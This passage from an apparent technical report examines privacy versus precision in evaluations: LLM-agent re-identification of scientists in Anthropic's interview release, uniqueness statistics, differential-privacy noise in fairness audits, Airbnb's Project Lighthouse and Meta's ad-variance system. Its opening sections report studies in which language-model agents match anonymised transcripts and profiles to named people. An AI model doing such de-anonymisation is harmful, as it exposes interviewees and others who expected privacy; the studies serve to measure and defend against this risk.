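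To be able to check the matches, the researchers used 987 people who had publicly linked their LinkedIn profiles to their accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum. They removed names and links from the forum accounts, then had language models look for each person's account in pools of up to 89,000. When 90% of the matches they named were right, the models found 68.3% of the people among 1,000 accounts and 55.2% among 89,000. Making the pool 89 times larger therefore protected only about 13 more people in every hundred. An older method that compares structured attributes found 0.1%.

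These rates would probably be lower for people who try to stay anonymous, because the forum users had not hidden who they were. But the rates fell only slightly between 1,000 and 89,000 accounts, which suggests that the scientists would have gained little privacy from appearing in a much larger release.

### What removing names achieves

Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, tested how well removing names protects interviewees. They first tried to identify the interviewees in all 1,250 interviews and kept the 53 for which they could verify a match to one person or a small set of people, such as a paper's authors. They then ran Presidio, a Microsoft tool that detects and replaces names, dates and similar identifiers, and repeated the attack with three different models. Depending on the model, the attack still succeeded on 26 to 40 of the 53. A phrase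 such as "I led the first trial of this drug in children" may identify one person without containing a name.

The researchers had more success with a method that finds identifying passages and rewrites them in vaguer terms. Against its strongest versions, the attacks succeeded on zero to seven transcripts. The rewritten interviews kept 72% to 76% of the measured content, which paired facts about a participant's background with what the participant said.

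The missing quarter could matter disproportionately in an evaluation set. If a model fails mainly on unusual cases, the details that make a case unusual may both identify the person and cause the failure. Rewriting those details would then make the model look better than it is.

### Consent and anonymity

The day after the release, Li asked Anthropic to take the dataset down, at least temporarily, and to obtain consent again after explaining the risk. Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to the public release of their raw transcripts, and that it had advised them not to share identifying information if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". It then clarified in the dataset's description that the consent covered raw transcripts. By 8 January 2026 it had taken no further action.

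A spokesperson made the same point in Northeastern University's *Anthropic's 'anonymous' interviews cracked by professor with an LLM*. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had not attributed any response to an individual and that it follows rigorous procedures when research participants expect anonymity.

The reply addresses whether the participants consented to publication. Consent doesn't make them anonymous, because it doesn't make it harder for a reader to work out who they are. But if a participant knowingly agreed to publish an interview that identifies them, the matches reveal nothing they had not accepted.

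It is less clear that these participants knew what they were accepting. Li points out that the full consent process is not public, and that the script for the general workforce included a promise that answers "won't be personally attributed to you". Claude's follow-up questions also drew out details one at a time, so a scientist could become identifiable without giving an obviously identifying answer. Some participants criticised colleagues, who had not consented. For interviews completed after 23 March 2026, Anthropic's terms allow it to publish de-identified responses according to the choices participants make during the session.

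### Unique in the set or unique in the population

Each person in a smaller set has fewer others to hide among, but whether this makes the set riskier depends on what the attacker knows. A record is unique in the sample if no other record in the released set shares its quasi-identifiers, and unique in the population if nobody else in the whole group the set came from shares them.

Suppose a woman in a city of 100,000 is a patient in the invented hospital's evaluation set, and one resident in 100 shares her age band, sex and district. If a neighbour knows she is in the set, a single matching record is enough to find her. The chance that none of the other n − 1 records matches is

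(1 − 0.01)^(n − 1),

which is 83% for a set of 20, 14% for a set of 200 and practically zero for a set of 2,000. Against this neighbour, a small set is much more dangerous.

A neighbour who doesn't know whether a particular woman is in the evaluation set learns little from finding one record that matches her, because about 1,000 residents fit the same description. The neighbour could be certain the record was hers only if no other resident fit the description, and the size of the set doesn't affect that.

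*Estimating the re-identification risk of clinical data sets* (Dankar, El Emam and colleagues, 2012) illustrates the difference with 14 records that an attacker compares with a voter list. Nine of the records are unique in the sample by sex and year of birth, but only two of those are also unique on the voter list, so the attacker can be certain of only two matches.

They also drew random samples of many sizes from the records of about 1.5 million hospital patients in New York State. In the full data, 18% of records were unique on age, sex, partial postcode, length of stay and time since the last visit. Whatever the sample's size, close to 18% of its records were unique in the full data. By that measure, a random set of 200 records would expose about 36 people, and a set of 20,000 would expose about 3,600.

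### Why sampling seemed to protect people

Data holders have long treated the attacker's uncertainty as a safeguard. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, illustrate this with an invented insurer that publishes the records of 1,000 of its 100,000 customers. An employer finds a record with an employee's birth date, sex and postcode that lists a failed cancer treatment. The insurer can answer that the record might belong to any of the 99,000 customers it left out, which gives the employee plausible deniability.

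*De-identification Methods for Open Health Data* assesses the privacy risk of the Heritage Health Prize, a contest that used insurance claims, and relies partly on the attacker not knowing who is in the data. Its simulated attacker picks a random patient from the wider population, and averaging over 10,000 such attempts gives the risk to a random patient. But every patient who is not in the data counts as a failed attack, so the average can be low even if the patients in the data are easy to find.

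Rocher and colleagues showed that an attacker can often calculate how likely a match is to be right. If T other people in a population of N share the target's attributes, a match has a 1 in T + 1 chance of being the target. Averaging over the possible values of T gives

κ = (1 − (1 − p)^N) / (N p),

where p is the probability that a random person has those attributes. The attacker can estimate p from the released sample by modelling how common each attribute is and how the attributes go together. The researchers tested this on 210 populations drawn from censuses and surveys. With a model trained on a 1% sample, when the estimated probability that a person was unique exceeded 95%, the person turned out not to be unique in only 6.7% of cases on average.

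They also applied the formula to a famous case from the 1990s, in which the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney used the postcode, birth date and sex of William Weld, the governor of Massachusetts, to find his medical records. The expected number of other people with the same three attributes was about 0.54, which gives a 77% chance that the match was right. If the records had also shown that Weld had five children, the chance would have been 99.8%. With 15 demographic attributes, 99.98% of people in Massachusetts would be unique.

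Sampling therefore leaves some doubt about a match when an attacker knows three ordinary facts about a person, and almost none when the attacker knows 15. The calculation assumes that the released records are a random sample or carry weights that correct for differences from the population. Anthropic recruited the scientists it interviewed through crowdworking platforms, and their records were neither a random sample nor weighted in this way. But even without the calculation, a detailed account of a research project can narrow the search to a single team.

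Lermen and colleagues found that uncertainty about whether someone is included gives limited protection for text as well. Using Reddit users' posting histories, they calculated how well an attack would work if only one person in 10,000 had a match in the pool. At a setting where 90% of the matches it named were correct, the attack still found about 9% of the people who had a match.

### Which small groups are most exposed

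Claude also interviewed 125 creative professionals in the same way, which makes them a useful comparison. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) attacked all 1,250 interviews and accepted a match only if the same name appeared in at least three of four runs. This left 43 matches, or 3.4%. The rate was highest among the scientists, while only three of the matches were for creative professionals. Several runs can make the same mistake, so these figures are also uncertain.

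To test the attack against known answers, Wen and Li generated interviews from public facts about 822 people who had identified themselves on Reddit. Across 15 model configurations, the attackers confidently and correctly named 51% of the professors on average, but only 6% of the actors. The researchers attribute the gap to public records. A professor's university, field and publications together often fit only one person, whereas an actor shares credits with the rest of the cast. Membership of a specialised group is therefore most dangerous when public information about its members is easy to search, and a detailed record gives the attacker more to search for.

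In all the attacks on the scientists, the agents started from a transcript and searched for anyone who fitted it, so they didn't need to know who had taken part. Patients often lack the public trail that scientists have, but their relatives, neighbours and employers may know where they were treated, and can then find them in a small set with only a few facts. Gathering more facts is also getting cheaper. *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) found that agents matched professional investigators at answering intrusive questions about consenting volunteers, at one-eighteenth of the cost. A specialist clinic that releases detailed case notes therefore takes a greater risk than a general hospital that releases the same number of brief ones, especially if outsiders know who the clinic's patients are.

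## Auditing a recidivism model: what differential privacy costs in precision

Attackers could trace some of the scientists because Anthropic had published whole transcripts. An organisation that wants outsiders to check its model can instead keep the records private and publish only counts, with random noise added to each. Zaccour and colleagues simulated outside audits of two models to test whether auditors can still detect from such counts that a model treats racial groups differently.

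### The data, the auditor's access and the test

The first data set covers 25,835 people released on parole in Georgia between 2013 and 2015, each listed as Black or white. The researchers trained a model to predict who would reoffend within three years, and it was right 68% of the time. The second data set covers 221,702 low-income residents of New York State. The model for this set predicted who had public health insurance, with 77% accuracy. An agency might use such predictions to direct help to people without cover. The researchers trained each model on 70% of the records and audited it on the rest, so the evaluation sets held about 7,750 people for Georgia and about 66,525 for New York. They repeated this with 100 random splits.

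An auditor with the least access sees only a confusion matrix for each racial group, a table that counts the people the model flagged correctly, flagged wrongly, cleared correctly and cleared wrongly. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had no more access than this in 2021, when it investigated an algorithm used to detect fraud in childcare benefits. Its analysis still served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings against the government.

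An auditor with more access gets a row for each person, including the model's prediction. The news organisation ProPublica had such rows for its 2016 investigation of COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending. If the rows lack predictions, the auditor must train a copy of the model on part of the data and test it on the rest.

For the recidivism model, the researchers report the statistical parity difference, which compares how often the model labels Black and white people as future reoffenders, whatever they later did. A value of −0.07 means that it gives Black people this label more often, by 7 percentage points. For the insurance model they report the average odds difference:

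AOD = ½ [(FPR₁ − FPR₂) + (TPR₁ − TPR₂)].

FPR is the share of uninsured people whom the model wrongly lists as insured, and TPR is the share of insured people whom it correctly lists as insured. The subscripts stand for the disadvantaged and advantaged groups. Both models had fairly small racial gaps, so the researchers also built versions with large gaps by reassigning people's race in the data.

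They judged each audit against a 95% confidence interval from the full evaluation set. They checked whether the auditor would reach the same conclusion, or would instead see a gap where there was none, miss a real one or name the wrong group as disadvantaged. They also measured the share of the auditor's estimates that fell inside that interval.

### What small samples do without any noise

When the auditor received fewer records, the estimates stayed centred on the true value but varied more, especially below 1,000 records. The recidivism model's true gap was −0.07, but over 10% of samples of 1,000 records and 25% of samples of 500 gave a gap with the opposite sign. An auditor using one of those samples would have concluded that the model disadvantaged white people.

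The usual standard-error formula predicts fewer reversals, about 1% and 5%. The simulation combined estimates from resampled data and from models trained on different splits, which adds variation that an audit of one fixed model would not have. The reported rates may therefore overstate the risk for such an audit, though a sample of 500 is risky by either calculation.

When the researchers removed 70% of the records, 68% of the estimates on average stayed inside the full set's interval. Blanking out just 1% of the values in the five most important columns, and only for the disadvantaged group, had a similar effect, with 72% staying inside. Removing whole columns also made results unreliable if the auditor then ran the model on the remaining columns. In the insurance data, this happened after the removal of two or three of the least important of the 18 columns. Synthetic records, which contain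 no real people, hid most of the racial gaps.

Auditors who had to copy the model did about as well as the others when they tested it on the same number of people, but they used 70% of their records to train the copy. For the recidivism model, they would have needed about 160% more records than the full evaluation set to get 90% of their estimates inside the interval.

### What noise does to a confusion matrix

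The researchers then added Laplace noise to the confusion matrices. Each person appears in only one cell of one group's matrix, so the organisation can use its whole privacy budget, ε, for every cell.

Zaccour and colleagues conclude that an auditor can measure racial gaps accurately from such matrices. They think 1,000 records need an ε of about 0.5, while 0.05 is enough for sets of more than 5,000. The table, which covers the versions with large gaps, looks less encouraging. It shows the share of estimates that fell inside the full set's interval, and the last column gives the calculated share expected from sampling error alone.

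| Model and number of records | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | Expected without noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recidivism, 7,750 (full set) | 63% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Recidivism, 5,000 | 45% | 97% | 99% | 99% |
| Recidivism, 1,000 | 12% | 41% | 52% | 55% |
| Insurance, 66,525 (full set) | 73% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Insurance, 5,000 | 10% | 44% | 46% | 42% |
| Insurance, 1,000 | 4% | 8% | 20% | 19% |

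The calculation in the last column treats the n records as a random sample from the full set of N. The full set's interval extends 1.96σ/√N on either side of its estimate, where σ is the standard deviation for a single record. A sample's estimate differs from the full set's with a standard deviation of σ√(1/n − 1/N). The share inside the interval is therefore the probability that a standard normal variable lies within

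1.96/√(N/n − 1)

of zero. At ε = 1, the reported shares are close to this prediction in every row, so small samples explain nearly all of the low scores. The study's experiments without noise agree. Only 50% of estimates from about 1,550 recidivism records fell inside the interval, and only 20% of those from about 2,000 insurance records.

The favourable conclusion rests on the other check, whether the auditor would misread the result. An estimate can fall outside a narrow interval and still show correctly that a model strongly disadvantages one group. With 1,000 records and an ε of 0.5, an auditor can recognise a large gap but not measure it precisely. The conclusion is too favourable for small gaps. For a gap of −0.07, estimates from samples of 1,000 often had the wrong sign even without noise, and adding noise cannot make that less likely.

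The suggested ε of 0.5 is reasonable if the noise should add little to the existing error. In a sample of 1,000 from the recidivism data, sampling error in the parity difference has a standard deviation of about 2.9 points. If the sizes of the two groups are public, the noise at ε = 0.5 has a standard deviation of 1.2 points. The two errors are independent, so they combine as the root of the sum of their squares, which gives a total standard deviation of 3.1 points, 8% more than sampling error alone. At ε = 0.05, the noise alone has a standard deviation of 11.7 points, which would hide a 7-point gap.

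Zaccour and colleagues recommend noisy matrices for public release, provided that auditors are told the sample size and ε. They do not think the matrices can replace individual records, because an auditor with only totals cannot investigate why a gap exists. They also warn that a strict privacy budget could make results unreliable for people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once, who may need the strongest protection.

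### Why rare failures are harder to protect

The recidivism audit measured common events. The model was wrong about roughly 320 of every 1,000 people, so a few extra or missing errors barely change the count. Many safety evaluations look for much rarer failures.

Suppose a model fails with probability p in each of n independent cases. The number of failures varies from sample to sample with variance np(1 − p), which is close to np when p is small. Laplace noise with scale 1/ε adds a variance of 2/ε², so the published count has variance

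np + 2/ε².

The noise contributes more uncertainty than sampling does until the expected number of failures, np, reaches 2/ε². Because this threshold is a number of failures, not records, rarer failures require a larger evaluation set.

| ε | Expected failures at which noise and sampling error are equal | Cases needed if 1 in 1,000 fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2,000 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 8,000 |
| 0.1 | 200 | 200,000 |
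| 0.05 | 800 | 800,000 |

The recidivism model's 320 errors in 1,000 records have a sampling variance of 1,000 × 0.32 × 0.68, or about 218. The privacy noise at ε = 0.5 has a variance of only 8. If the model had made one error in the same 1,000 records, the sampling variance would be about 1, and the noise variance would be eight times as large.

Noise still reduces precision in sets that pass the threshold. Suppose an evaluator wants to estimate a failure rate with a standard error of 20% of its value. Without noise, the evaluator needs enough cases to expect about 25 failures. With noise, that number rises to 27 at ε = 1 and 84 at ε = 0.1. For a failure that occurs once in 1,000 cases, the set would need about 25,000 cases without noise, 27,000 at ε = 1 and 84,000 at ε = 0.1.

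### Showing that a failure rate is low

Suppose a developer wants to show with 95% confidence that a model fails in fewer than one case in 1,000. By the rule of three, about 3,000 cases without a failure are enough. But if the data holder publishes only a noisy count, that count can be zero even when there were failures, because negative noise can cancel them out.

A conservative calculation divides the permitted 5% chance of error equally between noise and sampling:

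1. Limit the noise. Laplace noise falls below −t with probability ½e^(−εt). Setting this to 2.5% gives t = ln(20)/ε, which is about 3 at ε = 1 and 30 at ε = 0.1. A published zero could therefore hide up to 3 or 30 failures.
2. Limit the failure rate. The number of rare failures approximately follows a Poisson distribution, which depends only on the expected number. Three or fewer failures occur with probability 2.5% when 8.8 are expected. Thirty or fewer occur with that probability when 42.8 are expected.
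3. Convert to cases. At a rate of one in 1,000, it takes about 8,800 cases to expect 8.8 failures and about 43,000 to expect 42.8.

A statistician can reduce these numbers by treating the two sources of error together. If there were k failures, the noise must be −k or lower for the published count to be zero or less, which has probability ½e^(−εk). Averaging this over the Poisson distribution with λ expected failures gives

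P(published count ≤ 0) = ½ exp(−λ(1 − e^(−ε))).

Setting the result to 5% gives λ = ln(10)/(1 − e^(−ε)), or 3.6 at ε = 1 and 24.2 at ε = 0.1. A published zero would then suffice with about 3,600 cases at ε = 1 or 24,000 at ε = 0.1.

However, even if the model never fails, the noise makes the published count positive half the time. To pass a flawless model 90% of the time, a test must accept published counts up to ln(5)/ε, which is 1.6 at ε = 1 and 16 at ε = 0.1. To still have a 95% chance of rejecting a model that fails once in 1,000 cases, the test needs about 6,000 cases at ε = 1 and 41,000 at ε = 0.1. Without noise, 3,000 cases are enough, and a flawless model always passes.

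### Ten subgroup measures from one budget

Evaluators usually want more than one number, and counts for overlapping subgroups have to share the privacy budget. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) note in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that the epsilons add up even if the analyst chooses each measure after seeing the earlier results.

If ten measures share a total budget of 1 equally, each gets 0.1. Under the conservative calculation, a published zero then requires 43,000 cases in each subgroup instead of 8,800. If a subgroup makes up 5% of the cohort, the cohort must contain 860,000 cases. With a total budget of 0.1, each measure gets 0.01, the noise could hide 300 failures, and each subgroup needs about 336,000 cases.

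Dwork and colleagues also give a rule that yields a smaller total epsilon for long series of analyses. It lets probabilities exceed the limit in the basic definition by a small amount, δ. With δ at one in a million, the total for m analyses grows roughly as 5.3√m times the epsilon of each, if that epsilon is small. For 1,000 measures and a total epsilon of 1, each measure can have an epsilon of about 0.006, instead of the 0.001 allowed by simple addition. For ten measures, the rule gives a larger total than simple addition.

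Publishing counts only for groups that do not overlap also saves privacy budget. Suppose the evaluators care about sex, age over 80 and minority status. These three attributes divide the cohort into eight cells, and each cell can use the full ε. A reader can add four cells to get the count for women, with a noise variance of 8/ε². Splitting the budget over three overlapping counts would give each a variance of 18/ε².

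This advantage disappears as the number of attributes grows. Ten yes-or-no attributes produce 1,024 cells, and a reader who wants the count for women must add 512 of them. The noise variance of that sum is 1,024/ε², compared with 200/ε² from splitting the budget ten ways. Evaluators can also publish fewer measures, but they have to decide which subgroups to leave out before seeing the data.

### When every device adds its own noise

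So far, one organisation has held all the records and added noise to the totals. If the records are on people's phones, users may not trust anyone to collect them. Under local differential privacy, each person adds noise before sending anything, so even the organisation collecting the data receives only noisy records.

Qin and Bai (2026), in *Classification Under Local Differential Privacy with Model Reversal and Model Averaging*, use such reports to evaluate classifiers. Some of the participants each return one noisy yes-or-no answer about the model's performance. In the classic method for protecting such an answer, randomised response, a person reports the truth with probability

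q = e^ε/(1 + e^ε)

and the opposite otherwise. If a share s of the reports say that the model was right, (s − (1 − q))/(2q − 1) is an unbiased estimate of its accuracy.

At ε = 1, people tell the truth 73% of the time. For a model with 90% accuracy and 1,000 participants, the standard error is 3.2 points, compared with 0.9 points if everyone answers truthfully. Matching the precision of truthful answers would take about 11 times as many people, or about 1,100 times as many at ε = 0.1. Qin and Bai also point out that when people must report many attributes, dividing the privacy budget among the attributes leaves very little for each.

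In *Federated Calibration and Evaluation of Binary Classifiers*, Cormode and Markov (2023) calculated the errors for several common measures when each of M devices holds one record. They compared local noise with distributed noise, where each device adds a small share of the noise and only the sum is visible, as in Xu and Cormode's method for hospitals. With distributed noise, the total is about as large as the noise a trusted record holder would add.

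To measure accuracy at any threshold, their method sorts the model's scores into B bins and counts the people in each. More bins describe the scores more finely but bring in more noise. With distributed noise, the error is roughly

1/B + √B/(εM).

The two terms are equal when B = (εM)^(2/3), which gives a total error of about 1/(εM)^(2/3). With local noise, the equivalent error is 1/(ε²M)^(1/3), which shrinks much more slowly as more devices join.

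| Devices | Distributed noise, ε = 1 | Local noise, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | 0.05 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

These figures leave out constant factors, so they show only the scale of the error. Cormode and Markov also ran simulations on synthetic data from three Kaggle contests, with 600,000 to a million records each. They used ε = 1 for distributed noise and a much weaker privacy guarantee, ε = 5, for local noise. Good accuracy required more than 10,000 devices with distributed noise and more than 100,000 with local noise.

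The simulations compared each noisy result with the exact result for the same devices, so the measured error doesn't include sampling error. An evaluator who wants to know how the model performs for everyone else has to add sampling error, which is about 2 points for 200 devices and a model with 90% accuracy.

Privacy noise matters less when sampling error is already large. Cormode and Markov found this for calibration, which is whether events given a probability of 70% happen about 70% of the time. Checking it requires estimating a separate rate for each bin from only some of the people. The sampling error in these rates outweighed the distributed noise, so the average calibration error was about 0.01 with or without that noise. Local noise raised the error to 0.02 or more.

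### How noise can make a reused test set more reliable

Noise does not always make an evaluation less trustworthy. A developer who repeatedly tests and adjusts a model on the same records can overfit it to them, as leaderboard contestants can. Collecting a new test set each time would prevent this, but that is expensive and sometimes impossible.

In *The reusable holdout*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues proposed differential privacy as a remedy. If one person's record can hardly affect the answers, the developer learns very little about the peculiarities of the test records and so cannot fit the model to them. The developer can still learn about patterns that hold across the population, because those do not depend on any one record.

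Their procedure, Thresholdout, keeps the test set behind an automatic gatekeeper. The developer may study the training data freely and then ask for a figure, such as a new model's accuracy:

1. The procedure calculates the figure on the training set and on the test set.
2. If the two differ by less than a noisy threshold, it returns the training figure. The developer learns only that the two sets roughly agree.
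3. If they differ by more, it returns the test figure with added noise and deducts one from a fixed budget of corrections.
4. When the budget is used up, it stops answering.

The researchers tried this on random data, with 10,000 records each for training and testing. Each record had 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin toss, so no model could do better than 50%. A simulated analyst looked for attributes that seemed to predict the label in both sets and combined 500 of them into a classifier. With an ordinary test set, the classifier's measured accuracy was over 63%. Thresholdout prevented this false improvement, though its answers could be off by up to 4 points, the threshold the researchers chose. When they made 20 of the attributes weakly informative, the analyst still found a good classifier.

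The formal guarantee needs a much larger set. With n test records, noise of scale σ and a budget of B corrections, Thresholdout has a total epsilon of

ε = 2B/(σn).

To keep the developer from overfitting by more than τ, Dwork and colleagues require an epsilon no larger than τ, which takes at least 2B/(στ) records. The noise must also be much smaller than τ, or the answers would be too inaccurate to use. Reducing the noise increases epsilon, and only adding records can lower it again.

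With the constants from their proof, one sufficient size for m questions and a failure probability β is

n = 1,536 · B · ln(4m/β)/τ².

The proof requires about 55 million records to answer 100 questions within 5 points with 95% confidence, given a budget of ten corrections. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment used settings below what the proof requires. Thresholdout still worked with 10,000 test records, so far fewer than the proof requires are probably enough in practice.

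The invented hospital's 200 patients are too few even by a much looser standard. If the noise has a scale of 1 percentage point, a budget of one correction already gives ε = 1. A budget of ten gives ε = 10, which lets one patient's record change the probability of an answer by a factor of 22,000. To reach ε = 0.1 with ten corrections, the hospital would need noise with a scale of 100 percentage points.

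## Airbnb and Meta: measuring racial gaps with protected data

The simulated audits of the recidivism model used records that already listed each person's race. Many companies don't have that information about their users, so to measure a racial gap they must first create the sensitive data and then protect it. Airbnb and Meta have both done this. They measure a live service instead of testing a model on held-out records, but they face the same conflict between precision and privacy. Airbnb protects privacy by grouping guests so that the records within each group match, while Meta adds noise to its counts.

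### Five guests in Project Lighthouse

Black guests had reported that Airbnb hosts turned them away because of their race. In 2020, Airbnb began using Project Lighthouse, which it developed with civil rights and privacy organisations, to measure the acceptance rate gap. This is the difference between the rates at which hosts accept booking requests from guests perceived as white and guests perceived as black. The system uses perceived race because hosts who discriminate act on the race they perceive.

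Basu and colleagues follow five guests through the system. The guests have the same counts as in the five-row table described earlier, but here Airbnb starts without knowing anyone's race.

| Guest | Accepted | Rejected | Counts after grouping | Partner's label | Final label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 and 1.5 | white | white |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 and 1.5 | white | black |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 and 1 | white | white |
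| 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 and 1 | black | black |
| 5 | 11 | 1 | dropped | – | – |

1. **Grouping.** The example uses k = 2, so every guest must have the same counts as at least one other. Guests 3 and 4 already match. The system gives guests 1 and 2 their average number of rejections, 1.5, and drops guest 5, whose 11 acceptances are too unusual.
2. **Separating names from counts.** Each remaining guest gets a random number. Airbnb keeps the numbers with the grouped counts. A second file lists the numbers with first names and profile photos, encrypted so that only an outside research partner can open it. Airbnb keeps no list that connects the numbers to user accounts.
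3. **Labelling.** People at the partner organisation look at each name and photo and record the race they perceive. They send back only the random numbers and the labels.
4. **Changing labels.** Airbnb joins the labels to the counts. Guests 1 and 2 are both labelled white, so anyone who knew guest 1's counts could infer the label. The system therefore changes one of the two at random.
5. **Measuring.** The system removes the random numbers, and an analyst compares the acceptance rates. Airbnb deletes the data after 30 days.

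The result is p-sensitive k-anonymity, which is k-anonymity with the added rule that every group of matching records must contain at least p different values of the sensitive attribute. Here k and p are both 2.

In this tiny example, the privacy protection removes the measured gap. Hosts accepted 50% of requests from white guests and 67% from the black guest under the partner's labels, but both rates are 55% under the final labels. Any table of such pairs would show no gap, because each pair must contain one white and one black guest with identical counts. Larger groups rarely need a changed label. In most of the team's simulations with k of at least 5, fewer than 1% of records were in a group with only one race.

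The photos are the main remaining weakness. An employee of the research partner could match them to public photos and so connect names to labels. Basu and colleagues rate the likelihood of this attack as high and its impact as medium.

### Why Airbnb did not start from differential privacy

Basu and colleagues decided against differential privacy as the base of the system, though they may add a form of it later. They wanted to stop attackers from learning a guest's perceived race with certainty. Differential privacy also hides whether a person is in the data and limits how much an attacker's guess can improve. The team did not need to hide membership, because being in the data does not reveal a guest's race. They were also mainly concerned about large-scale exposure, since anyone targeting a few guests could look at their profile photos.

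This choice lets attackers make good guesses. If four of the five guests in a group are labelled white, someone who knows a guest's counts can guess "white" with about 80% confidence.

Repeated analyses are another problem. Friedberg and Rogers (2022), in *Privacy Aware Experimentation over Sensitive Groups*, point out that if Airbnb wanted to add a variable, such as the day of the week, it would have to redo the whole procedure, and combining the old and new groupings might identify a guest.

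Friedberg and Rogers of LinkedIn propose randomising each person's group label once and using the result in every later experiment. This gives the label a differential privacy guarantee that does not weaken with reuse, but it loses so much precision that it needs far more extra users than Airbnb's method. For two groups of equal size, the wrong labels from randomised response at ε = 1 shrink the measured gap to 46% of its true size, so an analyst needs about 4.7 times as many users to detect it.

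### What grouping cost in statistical power

Airbnb tests new features by giving them to a random half of its hosts and checking whether the acceptance gap shrinks. Basu and colleagues simulated such experiments with artificial booking requests, which they grouped and relabelled as described above. They varied k from 1 (no grouping) to 100, the number of requests from 150,000 to 600,000, and the true change in the gap from 1 to 2.25 percentage points. They ran each combination about 1,000 times.

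With k at 5 or 10, the minimum detectable effect rose by 0 to 20%. The range is wide because the team tested true changes only in steps of 0.25 points, so the minimum either stayed the same or rose by one step.

The minimum detectable effect is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size. Offsetting a 20% rise in that effect therefore takes 1.2² = 1.44 times as many requests. An experiment that needed 400,000 requests without grouping would need 576,000 with it. If each guest sends the same number of requests as before, Airbnb also needs 44% more guests, which it can get by running the experiment for longer.

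The paper's detailed results for 400,000 requests suggest that the loss of statistical power at k = 5 is nearer the low end. Grouping made the estimates about 3% more variable and the average estimate about 3% smaller. Together, these changes raise the minimum detectable effect by about 5%, and offsetting that would take 11% more requests. At k = 100, the experiment would need roughly twice as many requests.

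When the gap truly shrank by 1 point, the average estimate of that reduction was 3.4% too small at k = 5 and 11.3% too small at k = 100. This bias hardly depended on the sample size, so a longer experiment can detect the improvement but will still slightly understate it. The team chose k = 5 and p = 2.

### Checking the data before anyone adds race

These simulations covered only one measure. As Airbnb began to study other parts of its service, it replaced custom simulations with general checks on the grouped data. *Measuring Data Quality for Project Lighthouse* (Bloomston, Burke and colleagues, 2025) describes these checks, which do not use anyone's race. One requires a correlation of at least 0.90 between the original and grouped values. In the five-guest example, the correlation is 1.00 for acceptances but only 0.58 for rejections, so the table would fail. It would also fail the requirement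 to keep 99% of records, because it drops one guest in five.

To test the thresholds, the team generated artificial versions of a public census data set and grouped them in about 400,000 ways. They compared statistical tests for racial differences before and after grouping. The tests led to the same conclusion as on the original data 95.7% of the time when the data passed the checks, compared with 74.3% when it failed.

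The checks also determine how much data Airbnb uses. An analyst calculates the sample size n that the study would need without grouping, then looks for the smallest sample between n and 2n that passes. In practice, 2n is usually enough, and one real analysis needed 200,000 records. But because the checks do not use race, they cannot show whether grouping damaged the data more for one race than for another.

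Airbnb also replaced its grouping software. The older tools applied the same ranges to a whole column, which blurred complex data too much. *Core Mondrian* (Bloomston, Burke et al., 2025) presents an algorithm that keeps splitting the data into smaller groups as long as each has at least k records. Ranges can then be narrow where many guests are alike and wide where few are. The algorithm usually drops no more than 1–2% of records, because dropping more could bias the results for underrepresented groups.

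On census data with four attributes, a score for preserved detail was close to its maximum of 1 at k = 5. It fell to 0.90 at about k = 200 and to 0.50 at k = 1,000. With eight attributes, it was 0.94 at k = 5. The team compared the algorithm with an earlier one of the same type, which preserved less detail, but did not compare it with the software it replaced. Both papers appeared in October 2025 and describe Project Lighthouse as a system in regular use.

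### Meta's settlement over housing ads

In June 2022, the US government sued Meta for discrimination in housing ads. An advertiser chooses who is eligible to see an ad, but Meta's algorithms decide which of those people see it. The government alleged that the algorithms relied partly on characteristics that the Fair Housing Act protects, such as race and sex. Meta settled within a week. According to the Justice Department's summary of *United States v. Meta Platforms*, Meta paid $115,054, the maximum penalty under the act. It also agreed to develop the Variance Reduction System (VRS).

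The VRS compares two shares for each demographic group g. The delivery ratio d_g is the group's share of the ad's impressions, where each showing of the ad counts as one impression. The eligible ratio e_g is the group's share of all the ad impressions, from any advertiser, that the eligible audience received in the previous 30 days. The settlement defines the variance of an ad as

V = ½ Σ (over all groups g) |e_g − d_g|.

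Variance here, V, is the smallest share of impressions that would have to move between groups for the two distributions to match, which differs from variance in the statistical sense. If men and women each have an eligible ratio of 50% but men receive 40% of the impressions, V is ½(0.1 + 0.1), or 10%.

Meta auctions each opportunity to show an ad. In *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023) explain that the VRS raises or lowers a housing ad's bid for particular users to reduce the variance. In Meta's two-week trial, the stronger of two versions cut the share of ads with a variance above 10% by 76% for gender and 54% for estimated race.

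Users report their own gender, but Meta estimates race from surnames and postcodes. Airbnb had considered the same method and found it too inaccurate for measuring the acceptance gap. Wrong estimates mix the groups, which makes real differences look smaller. In *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2025) simulated outside audits and found that such errors can hide real skew, especially in small samples.

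The settlement's targets are for coverage, the percentage of housing ads with a variance at or below a limit. *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), a report by the outside reviewer, Guidehouse, gives the targets and the results for May to August 2024.

| Measure and limit | Target, at least 300 impressions | Result | Target, over 1,000 impressions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
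| Gender, 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

### How much of the variance could be chance

Suppose each of an ad's 300 impressions is equally likely to go to a man or a woman. The standard error of the men's share is

√(0.5 × 0.5/300) = 0.029,

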